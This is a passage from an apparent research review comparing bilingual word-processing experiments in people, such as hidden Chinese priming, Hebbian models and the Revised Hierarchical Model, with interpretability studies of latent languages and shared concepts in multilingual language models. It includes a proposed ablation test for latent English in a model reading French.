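Thierry and Wu's students saw only English. They presumably knew that the experimenters wanted Chinese speakers, so their Chinese may have been somewhat active, but the task did not require it.

Tests of models often mix languages. Wendler and colleagues' French–Chinese prompt contained no English, but it required the model to connect "fleur" with its equivalents in other languages, and "flower" may have appeared as one of them. A reader of a French novel doesn't need to make that connection. Schut and colleagues' experiments with open-ended text are closer to Thierry and Wu's design. English words also appeared in the models' middle layers in those experiments, so mixed prompts can't be the only reason that researchers find English there.

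The bias works differently in people and models. People may arrive at an experiment with a lasting readiness to use one of their languages. A standard language model carries nothing over from one prompt to the next, so a researcher controls all the context it receives. But within a prompt, the model can draw on its hidden states for every earlier token, so an English instruction at the top, or a hidden English message from the developer, stays available for the whole text. This makes models easier to contaminate than people, but also easier to check. A researcher could give a model the same French sentence after an English instruction, after a French instruction and after no instruction, and measure how much the English signal changes.

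Another advantage of Thierry and Wu's design for research on models is that it doesn't require decoding a word. The evidence is a change in the response to the second word, which is in English, the language the person is already reading. An equivalent test of a model would avoid the problem that the logit lens may return English words because of how the method itself works.

### An English vocabulary with Chinese links

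The result shows that Chinese affected how the students read English, but not when this influence occurred. Costa, Pannunzi and colleagues (2016) argue in *Do bilinguals automatically activate their native language when they are not using it?* that it could have occurred years earlier, while the students were learning English.

They compare this with an argument about spelling. People find it harder to recognise a spoken word such as "beak", whose ending can be spelled in more than one way, than a word such as "luck", whose ending has only one spelling. Listeners may activate spellings whenever they hear a word, or learning to read may have permanently changed how they store the sounds, so that they no longer need to activate the spelling.

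In the same way, a Chinese child who learns the word "train" may think of *huo che*, which brings to mind *huo tui* and then "ham". If this happens often enough, "train" and "ham" become linked directly. Ten years later, the student would process "ham" slightly more easily after reading "train" because of this inherited structure, without activating any Chinese.

Costa and colleagues built a small computer model to show that this could work. It has six nodes, one for each of the words "train", "ham", "apple", *huo che*, *huo tui* and *pin guo* (apple). Oppenheim, Wu and Thierry (2018), in *Found in translation*, set out its workings from the original code:

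1. Every link between two nodes starts with a strength of 0, except the link between *huo che* and *huo tui*. That one starts at 0.12 because the words sound alike.
2. On each of 30,000 training trials, the program picks an English word. It gives that word 40 units of input, its Chinese translation 15 and every other word 4, plus some random noise.
3. Activation spreads along the links until it settles. Each node's activation *a* is its own input plus what it receives from the others: *a*ᵢ = inputᵢ + Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼ, where *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from node *j* to node *i*.
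4. If a node's activation is above 20, the links into it grow. They grow faster when the node at the other end is more active. Growth slows as a link approaches a strength of 1 and as training goes on, and no link ever gets weaker.

This kind of learning is called Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Its usual slogan is that neurons that fire together wire together.

Without noise, "train" has an activation of 40 the first time the program presents it. *Huo che* settles at about 15.7 and *huo tui* at about 5.9, because the two Chinese words activate each other. The remaining words stay at 4. Only "train" is above 20, so only the links into "train" grow, and the link from *huo che* grows by far the fastest.

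When the program presents "ham", the links into "ham" grow stronger, mainly the one from *huo tui*. When it later presents "train", *huo che* becomes active and passes some of its activation through *huo tui* to "ham", making "ham" slightly more active than "apple". The direct link between "train" and "ham" therefore strengthens slightly faster than the one between "train" and "apple".

After training, Costa and colleagues presented the English words to the model 8,000 times with learning switched off. "Train" activated "ham" more than "apple", as in Thierry and Wu's bilinguals. They then disconnected the Chinese part of the model and repeated the test. The result was almost the same, which they took as proof that the effect can persist without any Chinese activity.

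### What the disconnection left in place

Oppenheim, Wu and Thierry asked Costa and colleagues for their code, reran it and got the same results. Wu and Thierry were defending their own finding, but the argument rests on Costa and colleagues' program. All three then looked at what the disconnection had actually removed.

It had removed the links from English words to Chinese words, but these links had never grown, because the Chinese nodes stayed below the threshold of 20. The links from Chinese to English remained, and the program still gave *huo che* its 15 units of input every time it presented "train". Activation could therefore still travel from *huo che* to *huo tui* to "ham", as before.

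The researchers measured the advantage of "ham" over "apple" with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation. It was 0.37 both with the Chinese part connected and after the original disconnection. When Oppenheim and colleagues then cut the links in both directions and gave *huo che* only the background input of 4, the effect fell to 0.046. The average activation was 4.98 for "ham" and 4.82 for "apple".

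If an ablation doesn't change the results at all, researchers should suspect that it hasn't removed anything. Here the identical results were a clue, but nobody followed it up until someone else reread the code.

The idea of inherited links could still be right despite the corrected result. The direct link exists in the model, and its strength depends on settings such as the learning rate and the threshold, which nobody has measured in a human brain. Oppenheim and colleagues accept that another model of the same idea might do better. But Costa and colleagues set out to prove that inherited links could be strong enough to explain the N400 effect, and their model, once corrected, shows only that such links could exist.

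### The other objections

Oppenheim and colleagues think a better model would have problems too, because nothing in this one can weaken a link. Overlapping words keep strengthening each other until any word activates all of them. Only the slowdown in learning prevents this within 30,000 trials. With the settings that Costa and colleagues first published and later corrected, the model could not distinguish "train" from "ham" by the end of training.

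Most models of learning weaken links that turn out to be useless. The link between "train" and "ham" is useless for reading English, so a learner who reads about ham with cheese and toast should gradually lose it. The link could survive if Chinese words kept refreshing it, but they would have to be active to do so.

The model also doesn't represent meanings, although Thierry and Wu's participants were judging them. In their experiment, the hidden repetition had about half as large an effect as related meaning (roughly one microvolt against two). A leftover link between unrelated words seems unlikely to be half as strong as a link that the reader uses every day.

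Other findings are hard to explain if the two languages are disconnected. When people read a word in their second language, similarly spelled words in their first language affect how quickly they recognise it. Direct links between English words don't explain this effect well, because the similarity is between an English word and a word in another language, such as Dutch or French.

Costa and colleagues had already acknowledged that their model was a proof of concept and that real bilinguals probably restrict their first language gradually. They claimed only that the evidence fits both the view that translation equivalents become active and the view that they stay inactive. They expected links inherited from the first language to fade in people who stop using it. They also warned that it might be difficult to find an experiment that can distinguish the activation of Chinese from a vocabulary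 that Chinese has reshaped.

### Attempts to settle it with people

In *Testing for Nonselective Bilingual Lexical Access Using L1 Attrited Bilinguals*, Pu, Medina and colleagues (2019) tested 25 Spanish–English bilinguals in San Diego, all fluent in English, who had lost varying amounts of their Spanish. The hidden connection was now in Spanish, as with "bone" and "egg" (*hueso* and *huevo*). They reasoned that if active Spanish causes the effect, people who have lost more Spanish should show less of it, but if old links within English cause it, the loss should make no difference.

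The N400 showed no hidden effect across the whole group, but it varied with how much Spanish the participants had lost (a correlation of 0.41 at one electrode). Pu and colleagues count this as evidence that Spanish was active, but the subgroup results are less convincing. The twelve participants with the least loss showed a reduction that wasn't significant. The eight with the most loss showed a significant effect in the opposite direction, which neither account had predicted.

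Costa and colleagues had said that inherited links may disappear when people stop using their first language, so both accounts predict a smaller effect in people who have lost more Spanish. This experiment therefore can't show which account is right.

Costa and colleagues also noted that, on their account, English could leave traces in a Chinese vocabulary, but they knew of no evidence that it does. Yang, Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Bilingual Brains Learn to Use L2 Alliterations Covertly like Poets*, have since found an effect in this direction. When advanced learners of English read pairs of Chinese words whose English translations began with the same sound, their N400 changed, but their reaction times again did not. This is easy to explain if English was active while they read. Inherited structure could also explain it, but only if learning English had rearranged a Chinese vocabulary that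 was already in place.

In 2011, Zhang, van Heuven and Conklin reported that the hidden effect appeared even when people couldn't consciously see the first word, but an attempt to replicate this finding failed. In the 2011 study, people saw an English word such as "east" (*dong*) for 59 milliseconds between two strings of symbols, followed by a word such as "thing" (*dong xi*). They had to decide whether the second item was a real English word, and they were 75 milliseconds faster when the Chinese translations overlapped, as in this example.

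Wen and van Heuven tried to extend this finding in *Limitations of translation activation in masked priming*, but could not reproduce it in three experiments with 118 Chinese–English bilinguals. They tested shared sound alone, one-character and two-character words, and a first word shown for twice as long. The last experiment repeated the 2011 study exactly, but with 52 people instead of about 30. Average reaction times were 944 milliseconds with the overlap and 941 without it. Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, favoured no effect.

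The participants could process words shown this briefly. They responded 232 milliseconds faster when the hidden first word was the Chinese translation of the English word that followed, and about 44 milliseconds faster when it was a Chinese word that only shared a character with that translation. Wen and van Heuven conclude that people activate the Chinese translation of an English word they can see, but not of one shown too briefly to notice. However, these last two tests put Chinese words on the screen, which may have made the participants more ready to use Chinese even if they didn't notice the words.

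Wen and van Heuven stress that their result doesn't contradict Thierry and Wu, whose participants saw the first word for half a second and had to think about its meaning. The failure is fairly consistent with co-activation, because 59 milliseconds may be too short for a reader to get from an English word to its meaning and then to the Chinese. Inherited links explain it slightly less well. If "east" and "thing" were directly connected within English, a brief glimpse of "east" might be expected to help. But words shown this briefly have weak effects in a second language anyway, so the failure is only weak evidence against inherited links.

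By 2024, researchers largely treated the question as settled. In *Sub-Lexical Processing of Chinese–English Bilinguals*, Chen and Rossi take it as established that bilinguals activate words in both languages while reading in their second, and ask whether they also activate parts of words in both. Co-activation is probably the better explanation, mainly because it also accounts for the effects of similarly spelled words. But no one has been able to test it by disabling a student's Chinese and then retesting her English.

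### English now or English during training

Claims about latent languages have the same ambiguity. When the logit lens decodes "flower" from Llama-2's middle layers, the model could be actively using English, or the word could be a trace of its training on English. The logit lens output would be the same in both cases.

*Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) provides the best-controlled evidence that one language can influence another. The researchers trained 40 small models of 310 million parameters each to test whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English words. Some models learned only English. The others learned English and one of eight other languages, such as Chinese, Persian or German, in alternating blocks of equal size. The models otherwise had the same design and training recipe.

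Two separately trained models use different coordinates, so their numbers can't be compared directly. The researchers therefore rotated one model's space to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red against white or rice against bread. Their motivating example is a wedding dress, which might sit closer to white or to red depending on what other language the model had learned.

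For each contrast, the disagreement *D* between two models is the average difference in position over the 1,000 concepts. Even two English-only models disagree somewhat if they start from different random numbers, so the researchers subtracted this ordinary disagreement:

Δ = *D*(English-only, bilingual) − average *D*(English-only, English-only)

A bilingual model trained for as long as an English-only one is trained on half as much English, and giving it the same amount of English doubles its total training. No single comparison can match both the length of training and the amount of English, so the researchers ran each kind, with the same English documents and with different ones.

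| What the two models had in common | English documents | Median Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | Different | 0.18 |
| Total training | Same | 0.53 |
| Total training | Different | 0.32 |

Δ was above zero for every language in every comparison. It was close to zero for the numbers the models first look up for each word and largest, on average, in the middle layers. The direction also varied, so two second languages could move the same English concept towards opposite ends of a contrast.

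The apparent size of the effect depends on the measure. When the researchers compared each concept's 25 nearest neighbours instead, the extra disagreement was tiny, and it was smaller inside the layers (0.015) than in the initial word vectors (0.029). They trained only one model for each bilingual condition, so some of the differences between languages may be due to chance. They also didn't test whether the effect changes the models' output.

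This is good evidence that training on a second language changes how a model handles English. It is weaker evidence for inherited structure than it looks, because the bilingual models could still use their second language during the test. A model trained on Chinese might place "wedding dress" closer to red because Chinese reshaped its English during training, or because the English words activate Chinese representations in the middle layers. Mukherjee and colleagues say that their controls don't identify the mechanism. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to remove Chinese from a trained model and measure the English concepts again.

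### A test for a model

A researcher can try to remove one of a model's languages and leave the other, which no one can do with students, and then repeat Thierry and Wu's experiment. A proposed method follows.

The French words "marteau" and "jambon" have unrelated meanings and don't look or sound much alike, but their English translations, "hammer" and "ham", share their first three letters. If English plays a part when a model trained mostly on English reads French, "marteau" might make "jambon" slightly more expected, which would naturally be measured as a drop in surprisal.

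"Jambon" might be less surprising after "marteau" for reasons that have nothing to do with English, so the test needs controls. "Tournevis" (screwdriver) can stand in for "marteau", and "fromage" (cheese) for "jambon". If *S*(jambon | marteau) is the surprisal of "jambon" after "marteau", the hidden effect is

*E* = [*S*(jambon | tournevis) − *S*(jambon | marteau)] − [*S*(fromage | tournevis) − *S*(fromage | marteau)]

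Suppose, with invented numbers, that "jambon" has a surprisal of 11.6 bits after "tournevis" and 11.2 after "marteau", while "fromage" has 10.9 and 10.8 after the same two words. Then *E* is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 bits. The subtraction removes any general tendency for "marteau" to make foods more likely, or for "jambon" to be a likely word. One set of four words would be too little evidence, so the test would need a couple of hundred sets, matched for frequency and length. All prompts, including any instructions, should be in French.

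Thierry and Wu's control groups also have counterparts in models. A model trained only on French should show no effect. If it shows one, the words are associated in French text for some other reason. The English-trained model should also be tested on "hammer" and "ham" in English, to check that similar words prime each other in the model at all.

Word pairs whose English translations share only letters may be a weak test of a multilingual model. If "hammer" and "ham" are separate tokens, the model's input doesn't show that they share three letters, and the model has to learn their similarity indirectly. Pairs whose translations share a whole token would be a stronger test. The French words "papillon" (butterfly) and "beurre" (butter) would work with a tokeniser that splits "butterfly" after "butter". The original experiment would also work with a mostly Chinese model that is given "train"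 and "ham", because the Chinese translations of both words begin with *huo*, which Chinese models often store as a token of its own.

If the effect appears, the next step is to ablate the English-specific directions in the model's hidden states and measure *E* again. The four possibilities from the start of this report predict different results. The last column of the table refers to ordinary pairs of French words with related meanings, such as "couteau" and "fourchette" (knife and fork).

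| What is happening | Hidden effect before ablation | Hidden effect after ablation | Ordinary French priming after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation through English | Present | Gone | Weaker |
| Co-activation of English | Present | Gone | Unchanged |
| Inherited structure | Present | Still there | Unchanged |
| Probe artefact | Absent | Absent | Unchanged |

A mixture is possible, in which case the effect would shrink without vanishing. Even if the effect never appears, a model could still have inherited other things, such as the American assumptions about when school starts that Llama-2 seems to have. Training also weakens connections that don't help a model predict the next word, and a connection based on "hammer" beginning like "ham" doesn't help in French. So Oppenheim and colleagues' objection about unlearning applies to models too, and such inherited connections should be weakest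 in models trained on the most French.

### What a clean ablation requires

The simplest way to remove a direction from a hidden state *h* is to subtract the part of *h* that lies along it. For a set of perpendicular directions *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, each of length 1, the new state is

*h*′ = *h* − Σ (*h* · *v*ₖ)*v*ₖ

Removing English from the state for "jambon" is not enough if the state for "marteau" still contains something like "hammer", because the model can attend to it. This would be like the mistake of leaving *huo che* switched on in the six-node model. The ablation has to cover every position in the text and every layer, since a later layer could work out the English word again from the French one.

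The researcher then has to check that the English has really gone. The ablated model should fail to translate "marteau" into English and should still answer questions and continue text in French about as well as before. If its French collapses, the disappearance of the hidden effect means very little. Removing the same number of random directions, or directions specific to German, should leave the effect alone. (A later section looks at attempts to disable the parts of a model that serve a single language.)

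The hardest part is choosing the directions, which need to carry information about the form of English words. A researcher could find them by training a classifier to predict a word's first letters from the model's hidden states as it reads English, using words that don't appear in the test. The average difference between English and French states is easy to compute, but it mostly captures which language the model is handling. Removing it might take away the label "English" and leave the resemblance between "hammer" and "ham" intact.

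The classifier shouldn't be trained on French words. If the model has inherited a link between "marteau" and "jambon", a classifier trained on French could use that link to predict the English letters. The ablation would then remove the inherited structure along with any active English, and the result would look like evidence for co-activation.

Even with all of this, a complete separation may be impossible. In the six-node model, each word has its own node, so it is clear what counts as Chinese. In a language model, "marteau" and "hammer" share most of their dimensions. Brinkmann and colleagues found that ablating shared components damaged the grammatical information in several languages at once. If the same directions represent both English and French word forms, there is no clear boundary between the two languages, and a researcher can only report how much of the effect remains as more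 English is removed.

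## Shared or separate stores of words and meanings

In 1953 the linguist Uriel Weinreich described three ways a person could know both the English word "book" and its Russian equivalent "kniga". In coordinate bilingualism, each word has its own meaning. In compound bilingualism, the two words share one meaning. In subordinate bilingualism, only "book" connects directly to a meaning, and the person understands "kniga" through "book".

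Weinreich applied these types to words more than to people, and allowed that one person could combine them. Later writers used them to classify people by how they had learned their languages. They called a child who hears two languages at home a compound bilingual, a child who speaks one language at home and another at school a coordinate bilingual, and someone who learns a language late, by translating, a subordinate bilingual.

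The types mix the question of whether a bilingual's languages share meanings with the question of whether the speaker accesses the meaning of a word in the weaker language directly. Most psychologists came to accept that the languages share meanings to a large extent, but argued about the second question.

### The Revised Hierarchical Model

The best-known account of the route is the Revised Hierarchical Model, which Judith Kroll and Erika Stewart published in 1994. It has a large store of L1 words, a smaller store of L2 words and one store of concepts that both languages use. The links between the stores differ in strength:

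| Link | Strength |
|---|---|
| L1 word and concept | Strong |
| L2 word and concept | Weak at first, stronger with practice |
| From L2 word to its L1 translation | Strong |
| From L1 word to its L2 translation | Weak |

The strengths of the links come from how people learn a language later in life. A Dutch speaker learns "bicycle" by attaching it to "fiets", the Dutch word she already knows, so she practises going from the English word to the Dutch one. As her English improves, "bicycle" becomes linked directly to the concept, but its link to "fiets" remains. In Weinreich's terms, her bilingualism starts out subordinate and becomes more compound.

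The model therefore predicts that backward translation, from L2 to L1, can use the strong direct link between words, while forward translation, from L1 to L2, has to go through the concept. So backward translation should be faster and less affected by the meanings of the words.

Kroll and Stewart tested this by having fluent Dutch–English bilinguals translate lists of words in both directions. Some lists came from a single category, such as fruit, and others mixed categories. People name pictures more slowly when all the pictures belong to one category. The usual explanation is that thinking of a pear also activates apples and plums, whose names then compete with "pear". A task that slows down in this way therefore presumably involves meaning. The bilinguals were slower on single-category lists only in forward translation.

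Other translation experiments give conflicting evidence on this asymmetry. In *Transfer Between Picture Naming and Translation*, English–Spanish bilinguals named pictures and then translated words, some of them for things they had just named. Naming the pictures helped them translate into Spanish but not into English, as the model predicts. But in *Nonverbal Context Effects in Forward and Backward Word Translation*, people translated words shown with a colour or a picture, and a related colour or picture affected backward translation at least as much as forward translation. *Forward and Backward Word Translation by Bilinguals* (1994) also found that meaning affects backward translation, and the differences between the directions were generally small.

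### The case for abandoning the model

By 2010 the model dominated the field, but Brysbaert and Duyck (2010) argued in *Is it time to leave behind the Revised Hierarchical Model* that researchers should drop it. Among other objections, they saw little evidence that bilinguals have two lexicons or can search one language without the other. When Dutch-English bilinguals read an English word, similarly spelled Dutch words partly affect how they recognize it, which is easier to explain if the words of both languages are in one store.

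They also objected to the direct links between translations. In most models of reading, words compete until one wins. If reading "bicycle" always activated "fiets", it would strengthen a competitor, which should make reading harder.

Their next objection was that L2 words have stronger links to meaning than the model allows. In 2004 Duyck and Brysbaert had found that people took longer to translate words for larger numbers, in both directions. The size of a number is part of its meaning, so even backward translation seemed to involve meaning. Finally, the model has one undivided store of concepts, although the meanings of translation equivalents often overlap only in part. French speakers call a tennis ball a "balle" and a football a "ballon", while English speakers can call both a "ball".

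Brysbaert and Duyck wanted to start again from computer models of how people read one language and extend them to two. Kroll, Janet van Hell, Natasha Tokowicz and David Green replied in the same journal issue. They accepted that the model needed revision, but said it mainly described how people produce words and how learners connect new words to meanings, which models of word recognition don't explain. They also pointed out that people could search two separate lexicons at the same time, so activity in both languages doesn't prove that there is only one lexicon.

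Brysbaert, Verreyt and Duyck (2010), in *Models as hypothesis generators and models as roadmaps*, answered the first point by counting citations and found that researchers had used the model as often for word recognition as for production. This shows that the criticism was relevant to how people used the model, but not that the model is wrong about production.

The critics are more convincing about fluent bilinguals, because several kinds of experiment found that meaning affects translation in a direction that was supposed to bypass it. The idea that beginners rely on their first language and gradually stop is much harder to dismiss. It is also hard to test, because the model classifies links only as "strong" or "weak", and a surprising result can often be attributed to the participants' proficiency.

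### Priming between translations

Translation is slow and deliberate, so researchers have also tested the links with masked priming, the technique Wen and van Heuven used, in which the first word appears for only about 50 milliseconds.

People reliably respond faster to an L2 word after its hidden L1 translation, even when the two words look and sound nothing alike. In the opposite direction, some experiments find a small benefit and others find none. This asymmetry is hard to reconcile with the Revised Hierarchical Model, in which the strongest link between words runs from L2 to L1. The model can still fit the results if this kind of priming works through meaning, to which L1 words are more strongly linked, but then the direct link between translations doesn't help explain them.

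One explanation for the asymmetry is that people have had less practice with L2 words, so 50 milliseconds may not be enough to get from an L2 word to its meaning. This fits the finding that people who learned Basque and Spanish as small children, and use both all the time, show about equal priming in both directions.

Another explanation, called the Sense Model, is that people know more senses of a word in their L1 than of its L2 translation. Suppose someone knows ten senses of a word in her first language and two of its English translation. Seeing the L1 word first activates both senses of the English word, but seeing the English word first activates only two of the ten senses of the L1 word. The model predicts that priming from L2 to L1 will become stronger if the task makes most of those senses irrelevant, as when people only have to decide whether a word names an animal. Several experiments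 have found this.

Neither explanation requires separate stores. A bilingual speaker with a single store of meanings could still show priming in only one direction because she knows the words of one language better. Likewise, a model's better performance in English is not enough to conclude that it has separate stores.

### Classifying ChatGPT by its answers

In *Don't Trust ChatGPT when your Question is not in English*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to find out which of the three types of bilingual speaker ChatGPT resembles. They took the types from a 1990 paper and tested the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT.

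They started with tasks whose answer survives translation, such as arithmetic. If *f* solves a task and *g* translates a text, these are the tasks for which

*g*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*g*(*x*))

so it makes no difference whether the translation comes before or after the solution. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a compound model should do equally well on such tasks in every language. If it didn't, they would turn to tasks whose answer can change in translation, such as explaining puns and writing letters. There a coordinate model should behave differently in each language, while a subordinate one should behave as if everything were in English.

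ChatGPT got 68% of 50 common-sense questions right in English, and between 48% and 58% in French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. On 50 factual questions it scored 96% in English and in French, but 80% in Japanese and 68% in Chinese. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT was not compound.

ChatGPT's Chinese writing also resembled translated English. Of the 250 cover letters it wrote in Chinese, fewer than 1% ended with the proper formal phrase, and 54% ended with a literal version of "Sincerely". The researchers asked it in Chinese for a famous brand of baseball bat, but used the Chinese word for the animal. ChatGPT answered as if nothing were wrong. When they replaced that word with the one for "tiger", it responded that the question made no sense.

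Zhang and colleagues describe ChatGPT in their introduction as a mixture of coordinate and subordinate, and in their conclusion as subordinate, with English as its native language. The accuracy scores support neither description very well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 90% of questions right in English and 72% in Chinese. Each type of bilingual could produce these scores:

- A compound model has one store of knowledge that gives the right answer 90% of the time, but it understands only 80% of the Chinese questions.
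- A subordinate model translates 80% of the Chinese questions correctly into English, and then answers 90% of those correctly.
- A coordinate model has a separate and smaller store of Chinese knowledge, which gives the right answer 72% of the time.

Comparing the answers question by question would help identify a coordinate model, which should sometimes answer correctly in Chinese a question it gets wrong in English. Compound and subordinate models should mostly fail in Chinese on the questions they fail in English. The comparison would not distinguish these two from each other, because each uses the same knowledge for both languages.

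The question about bats is better evidence, because the two Chinese words have nothing in common except their English translation. It resembles Thierry and Wu's experiment with "train" and "ham" and has the same ambiguity. ChatGPT could have been using English at the time, or it could have learned from English text to treat the two Chinese words as related. The letters could also be a kind of accent, since a model trained mostly on English text may have learned English conventions for letters and applied them to Chinese.

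### Classifying models by their hidden states

In *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Basirat (2025) looked for the same three types inside five smaller models, using 1,000 sentences in each of 21 languages. BLOOM and mGPT predict the next token, as ChatGPT does. The other three, mBERT and two sizes of XLM-R, read a whole text at once and fill in missing words.

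Basirat trained classifiers to tell from a hidden state which language the model was reading, and measured how much the state reduced the classifier's uncertainty:

usable information = 1 − *H*(language | hidden state) / *H*(language | nothing)

Here *H* is entropy. A score of 1 means that the state fully determines the language, and 0 means that it gives no information about the language. In BLOOM and mGPT, the score rose through the layers. In the other three models, it was high near the start, fell in the middle layers and rose again near the end. Basirat took clear separation between languages as a sign of coordinate learning.

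To look for compound learning, Basirat tested whether the states encoded a word's part of speech. They did, especially in the middle layers. But in BLOOM's upper layers, nouns and verbs formed separate groups within each language's region, instead of one noun group and one verb group shared by all languages. To look for subordinate learning, Basirat measured how far each language's states were from the English ones. In BLOOM and mGPT, the distance was largest in the middle layers, where the states should have moved closer to the English ones if the models relied on English.

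Basirat concluded that these models are mainly coordinate, with some compound learning in the models that fill in missing words and little subordinate learning in any of them. The disagreement with Zhang and colleagues may be partly due to the models, since BLOOM and mGPT had much more balanced training than the early GPT models. It is also partly due to the linking hypothesis. A part of speech is a grammatical category, so the test provides little evidence about whether "knife" and "couteau" share a meaning. A classifier can also identify the language of a state even if everything else in the state is shared.

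### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether a model can use the same concept in several languages by moving hidden states from one prompt to another. They worked mainly with Llama-2 7B, whose layers they numbered from 0 to 31, and used the translation task of Wendler and colleagues, with five examples before the word to translate. In their example, the source prompt is for translating the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt is for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese.

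They first copied the hidden state at the last position of the source prompt, where the model is about to write its answer, into the same position of the target prompt. They did this one layer at a time for 200 pairs of prompts and let the model continue.

| Layer of the copied state | What the model usually wrote |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬", "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "limone", "lemon" in Italian |
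| 17–31 | "libro", "book" in Italian |

Up to layer 11, the copied state made no difference. From layer 12, it carried the output language but not the word, so the model wrote the original concept in the new language. In later layers, it carried both. The output language appeared before the content, as in Qian and Scherrer's study of whole sentences. This order doesn't always hold, though, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual questions that found the opposite.

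This result is compatible with two arrangements. The model could represent the concept separately from the language and put it into words at the end. Or it could represent "German *Buch*" as one inseparable unit and use a separate procedure for each pair of languages, such as German to Italian.

The researchers next changed the concept while keeping the output language. They copied the state at the last token of the word being translated, instead of at the end of the prompt. The final position collects information about this word over several layers, so they replaced the word's state at the chosen layer and every later one to prevent the model from picking up the original word, "lemon", from a later layer. When the replacement started anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15, the model wrote "book" in Chinese. When it started later, information about "lemon" had already reached the final position.

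Both arrangements allow this, so the decisive experiment used an average. The researchers took the states for "book" from five prompts with different input and output languages. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each state is the sum of a concept part *z*_C and a language part *z*_ℓ, the average of *k* states is

(1/*k*) Σ (*z*_C + *z*_ℓᵢ) = *z*_C + (1/*k*) Σ *z*_ℓᵢ

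Averaging preserves the concept but blends the languages. If concept and language were inseparable, the average would be a mix of five different representations, none of them French, and a procedure for translating French into Chinese should work poorly on it.

Llama-2 did better with a state averaged over prompts in different language pairs than with a state from a single prompt. Averaging over several prompts in the same language pair did not bring this improvement, so the benefit came from mixing languages. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in several other models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Aya 23. Llama-2 could also write a dictionary-style definition from an averaged state, about as well as when it was given the word itself.

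This is much stronger evidence for shared concepts than any classifier provides, because the model had to use the state it was given. But it doesn't show that the concepts are independent of English. If the model turns "Buch", "boek" and "libro" into something like the English word "book" at an early layer, the average would still be "book" and would work just as well. The experiment rules out a separate store for each input language, but it doesn't rule out that the model works like a subordinate bilingual who translates everything into English.

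### A shared space with and without English

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate shared meaning from English in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. (This is Zhaofeng Wu, not the Yan Jing Wu of the Chinese–English experiments.) The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one brain region combines information from other regions about sight, hearing and so on.

Researchers gave four models 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations, and measured how similar the hidden states were at each layer. Hidden states can be similar for reasons unrelated to meaning, so the researchers subtracted the average similarity between sentences that weren't translations of each other. In all four models, translations had more similar hidden states than mismatched sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers.

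They then applied the logit lens to ordinary Wikipedia text. The mostly English Llama models showed English in the middle layers when processing Chinese, and Baichuan-2, a mostly Chinese model, showed Chinese when processing English. BLOOM showed no clear language there, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. Yet BLOOM's states for translations were similar. So a model can represent translations similarly even when the lens finds no latent language, which counts against the idea that the English words in Llama are what make shared representations possible.

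To test whether the shared space affects what a model writes, Wu and colleagues steered Llama-3 with the difference between its vectors for "Good" and "Bad" as it continued Spanish and Chinese reviews and posts. The text became more positive, or more negative when they reversed the difference. English words steered the model about as well as Spanish or Chinese ones. They also used a vector made from the English words "three" and "two" to steer arithmetic. Models then wrote 2 instead of 3 after "4=1+", and often added "+1" to make the sum correct.

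These interventions show that the languages share some directions. But good and bad are very broad properties, and languages could share those without sharing finer distinctions, such as the one between a lawyer and a solicitor.

### How shared concepts form during training

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated concept patching at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They used 398 hand-translated nouns and counted a success only if the model wrote the whole word correctly. From early in training, patching in an averaged state produced the intended word at least as often as asking the model to translate it, for most pairs of languages.

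They also compared the averages, which contained no English, with states from prompts in which the model only had to copy an English word. If the shared concepts were really English words, the English states should have worked best. For Chinese and Russian output, the English states did no better than the averages and sometimes did worse. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because an average over some forty language pairs has less noise than a state from a single pair. The result still makes a purely English store of concepts less likely.

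Native speakers then checked the answers by hand and found that some apparent improvements were not improvements in translation. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model had translated it as "avocado", but with an averaged state it wrote "attorney", the answer in the dataset. Few other languages use one word for both, so the average contained only one of the meanings. In other cases the model had copied a French word such as "tour" into English, and the averaged state made it write "tower" instead. Because averaging can raise the score by removing an ambiguity, these cases weaken the argument based on better performance in Dumas and colleagues' experiment. They don't undermine the basic result that the model can use an average.

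Averaging worked less well for rare words. With French and Spanish input, it made results worse for the rarest ones, so the languages may share common concepts more fully than uncommon ones.

EuroLLM's 26 checkpoints cover 4 trillion tokens, so they are far apart. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained their own model of the same size on nine languages and saved it every 185 million tokens. When asked to translate a word, the model at first mostly repeated that word or one of the examples. This copying peaked at 56% of its answers. Shared word parts also caused errors, such as translating the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) as the French "irréparable". The model began to translate words that shared no tokens with their translations only after about 11 billion tokens of training.

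The researchers then combined the first and last layers of the finished model with middle layers from earlier in training. With middle layers from 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, the combined model translated 90% as well as the finished one, and with middle layers from 25 billion tokens it reached 98%. The middle layers had therefore mostly stopped improving while the first and last layers were still learning to convert words into the middle layers' representations and back. If EuroLLM developed at a similar rate, its shared concepts could have formed before the second checkpoint, too early for the first study to show whether separate concepts had come before them.

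This sequence only superficially resembles the Revised Hierarchical Model, in which learners start with links between words and later rely on meaning. A Dutch beginner who connects "bicycle" to "fiets" already knows what a "fiets" is and has learned that the two words match, whereas a language model that writes "irrtümlich" when asked for French has learned neither the meaning nor the match. The language model was also learning all nine languages at once, so it had no first language to build on. (A later section covers the effect of learning languages in order.) Still, the idea of two routes applies to language models too. One route goes through a word's form and the other through its meaning, and they can give different answers to the same question.

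### Why boxes and links can mislead

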